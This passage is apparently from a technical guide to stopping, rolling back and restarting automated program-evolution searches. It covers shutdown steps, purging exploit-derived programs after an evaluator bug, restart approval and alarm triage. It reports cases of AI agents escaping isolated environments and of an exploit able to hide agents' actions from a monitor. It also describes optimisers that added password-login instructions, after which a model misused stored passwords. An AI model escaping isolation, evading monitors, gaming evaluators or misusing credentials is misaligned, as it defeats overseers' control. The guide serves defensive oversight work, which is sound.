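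These experiments don't show how often an ordinary search would delete its safeguards, because most of the loops were designed to propose deletions. Stronger models also did little harm with the reduced instructions. But keeping the safety text intact did not always prevent misuse. In three runs of the optimiser GEPA, the password rules survived word for word, yet two of the runs added an instruction to log in with the stored passwords. When the weaker model was tested with those two versions, it misused passwords in 2 and 5 of 40 runs.

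It is best to keep a search's stop controls where the search can't edit them. Operators should also test each control with the others switched off. The time limit should end a harmless test program that never finishes, and the process limit should contain one that keeps launching copies of itself. Operators should repeat these tests after changing the model or the machines.

### The order of a shutdown

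When a halting condition is met, the controller does the following:

1. **Cease generating.** It switches off the scheduler, withdraws the model's access key and clears the queue. Clearing matters because a start request may still be waiting. In AlphaEvolve's cloud service, according to Google Cloud, the stop command removes such requests.
2. **Cancel or finish running evaluations.** If the budget has run out, the evaluations can finish. If a candidate has broken out of its isolation, the controller ends them at once, along with every process they started. It also refuses results that arrive late, or a cancelled candidate could enter the population after the stop.
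3. **Block the release of results.** It suspends automatic deployment of the incumbent and lists the places where earlier versions are already in use.
4. **Preserve the logs.** It copies the population, prompts, evaluator and logs to storage that the search can't write to. It copies a candidate's disk before deleting its container, because the disk may hold the only evidence of what the candidate did.
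5. **Notify a named person.** The message gives the condition that was met, the program involved and anything still running. If that person doesn't reply within a set time, the controller contacts a second one.

The controller should send the message even if an earlier step fails, since that is when help is most needed. Copying a large log can take an hour, so the controller should send the message without waiting for the copy to finish.

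### What a pause leaves running

Pausing an AlphaEvolve experiment stops the generation of new code and the delivery of scores. Google doesn't control the customer's own machines, so evaluations there continue until the customer ends them. An experiment can have up to 30 programs in progress, and Google Cloud recommends a limit of 30 minutes per evaluation. A pause can therefore leave 30 processes running, which could use up to 15 more hours of machine time in total.

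The customer's software also keeps requesting new programs, typically every 15 seconds. The population, including any exploits, stays unchanged, and one command resumes the search. A pause suits an alarm that may be false, because the operators can continue without losing anything.

Ending a search should also shut down the evaluators and withdraw their access. A "completed" status does not guarantee that this has happened. In Google Cloud's reference, "completed" is listed as a terminal state, but customers can still resume a completed experiment. To end a search permanently, operators have to remove the permissions that would let someone resume it.

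### Removing an exploit from the family tree

Suppose the evaluator for the 26 circles has a bug. Its overlap check ends one circle early, so it compares only 300 of the 325 pairs and never tests the last circle against the others. The search has produced eight programs, numbered in order of creation, with these scores:

```text
1 (2.17)
├── 2 (2.41)
│   └── 5 (2.56)
│       └── 7 (2.66)   prompt also showed program 4
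└── 3 (2.48)
    └── 4 (2.62)
        └── 6 (2.75)
            └── 8 (2.91)
```

Program 8 triggers the stop because its score exceeds the proven limit of 2.877. The operators then recover the search as follows:

1. **Find the first affected program.** They run the independent exact checker on program 8 and its ancestors. In programs 8, 6 and 4, the last circle overlaps others. Programs 3 and 1 are valid, so the exploit entered this line with program 4.
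2. **Remove its descendants.** Programs 6 and 8 descend from 4. Program 7 does not, but the model saw program 4 in its prompt and copied the oversized last circle. The operators therefore remove 4, 6, 7 and 8.
3. **Repair the evaluator.** They extend the check to all 325 pairs. The four removed programs become tests that the new evaluator must reject.
4. **Rescore the stored population.** Programs 1, 2, 3 and 5 keep their old scores. This step would also catch a program that had found the same bug independently, which the family tree can't reveal.
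5. **Resume from the last verified state.** The population is now 1, 2, 3 and 5, and program 5 is the incumbent with 2.56.

If the operators had followed only the parent links and skipped the rescoring, program 7 would have become the incumbent and the search would have restarted from an exploit. They therefore need a record of every program in each prompt. Ishibashi and colleagues describe how agents in Vesper search the database of past attempts themselves, so the operators would need a log of those searches too.

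If these records are incomplete, it is safer to restore a copy of the population from before program 4. In this example, doing so would also discard program 5, which is valid and had no contact with the exploit.

In a long search, operators can find the first affected program faster by testing the middle of the ancestral line and repeatedly halving the range. A line of 1,000 programs takes about ten tests. This works only if no later edit removed the exploit.

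AlphaEvolve's service stores every program's source code and parents, but its reference describes no way to delete a program or change its score. The practical solution is to create a new experiment that starts from program 5. If the operators don't name a model, the new experiment uses the current default, so a restart can change the model unintentionally. The default changed from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon on 26 October 2026.

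### Why a restart needs more evidence

Suppose a needless stop costs $500 in idle machines and staff time, while continuing with a real fault wastes $20,000. Running the search is worthwhile only if the odds of a fault are below 500 to 20,000, or 1 to 40. The same threshold applies to stopping and restarting, but the two decisions start with different odds of a fault.

Before the alarm, the chance of a fault might be 0.5%, or odds of 1 to 199. Evidence that multiplies these odds by five is enough to justify a stop. If the alarm raises the odds to even (1 to 1), the operators need evidence that divides them by 40 before they restart. A weaker alarm requires less evidence to clear. But if a score exceeds a proven limit, the fault is certain, and only a repair can justify a restart.

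Before restarting after a fault, the operators should therefore be able to show that:

- they know the cause and can reproduce it with the old evaluator
- the repaired evaluator rejects every known exploit and still gives valid programs the right scores
- they have rescored the population and removed programs exposed to the exploit
- every stop control works when tested alone
- someone other than the author of the repair has approved the restart

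A search can run its first few hundred candidates as a trial, then pause until someone has reviewed the results. OpenAI did something similar with model training in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

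### Who may stop and who may restart

The controller and anyone who works with the search should be able to pause it without permission. Only a few named people should be able to restart it after a fault. The person who launched the search may be eager to continue, and the person who repaired the evaluator may overlook gaps in the repair, so neither should decide alone to restart it.

Google Cloud's reference lists two roles for managing AlphaEvolve experiments, editor and administrator, but no separate role for restarting them. Operators who want to separate permission to stop from permission to restart have to arrange it themselves, for example by letting most staff send only stop commands through the controller.

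OpenAI uses a similar division for its own models. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity after a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decision (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

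Some systems already approve their own changes. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent revised the starting program, score range and test cases for a search for large sets of code words. The software then confirmed that the evaluator scored five valid answers correctly and rejected seven invalid ones. It also audited the task and replayed 20 exploit files, none of which the evaluator accepted. About ten minutes after the revision began, the software installed the task and started the search, with the approver recorded as "kernel (autonomous mode)".

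These are good tests, and most human reviewers would want the same ones. They are most convincing for a task like this, where a program can check exactly whether two words conflict. But a person should still approve the restart after a real exploit, because replaying old exploits can't reveal a new one, and a system that approves its own repair may overlook the same gap twice.

### Automatic stops and human confirmation

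The main argument for automatic stops is speed. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, while the run continued (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). That is fast for a human response, but an AlphaEvolve experiment at its maximum size and duration produces about ten programs a minute, so it would produce roughly 180 in those 18 minutes. The delay can be eight hours if nobody is on duty overnight.

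An automatic stop also depends on a running monitor. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that in July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation for which the company had not switched on its monitors for unwanted behaviour. The company says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models. Agents may also evade a running monitor. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's system that summer and found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards.

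The case for human confirmation is that automatic stops can be wrong and waste work. If a false alarm cancels a four-day battery test on its last day, at least three days of testing are lost. A person may recognise that the alarm had a harmless cause, such as a backup program opening a planted file.

Making the automatic stop reversible removes most of this conflict. The controller can immediately pause generation and block releases, then leave a person to decide whether to cancel compute-intensive evaluations, delete programs or end the search. But if a running candidate breaches isolation, the controller should end it without confirmation, because it could do further damage during the wait.

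### Keeping people's attention for the right programs

Suppose a search produces 400 programs a night, and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. That makes four false alarms a night, or 120 a month. If the monitor also flags one real exploit that month, only one alarm in 121 is real. Someone who has dismissed a hundred false alarms will probably pay less attention to the next alarm.

Adding a second check before anyone gets a message is a better way to reduce false alarms than raising the monitor's threshold, which could miss the exploit. If this check removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps the real one, the person sees seven alarms a month instead of 121. Diario TI describes a similar system at OpenAI. Cheap detectors flag as much as possible, and increasingly expensive model reviewers examine what they flag before anyone gets an alert. The system also passes on a random 5% of the activity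 that the detectors did not flag, which can reveal what they miss.

Operators can test whether reviewers are still paying attention by occasionally adding a known exploit to the review queue, while keeping it from affecting the search. If a reviewer approves it, the team needs fewer alarms or more reviewers.

Even without false alarms, a reviewer can't read every program. At ten minutes each, 400 programs take about 67 hours, and a reviewer with 90 minutes each morning can read only nine. The best place to start is the chain of edits that led from the previous day's incumbent to the new one, because the final algorithm is likely to build on them. In the family tree above, program 8 has only four ancestors, and a reviewer who compared program 3 with program 4 would have seen the last circle grow into its neighbours. The reviewer can spend the remaining time on new kinds of alarm and a few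 randomly chosen programs from the population.
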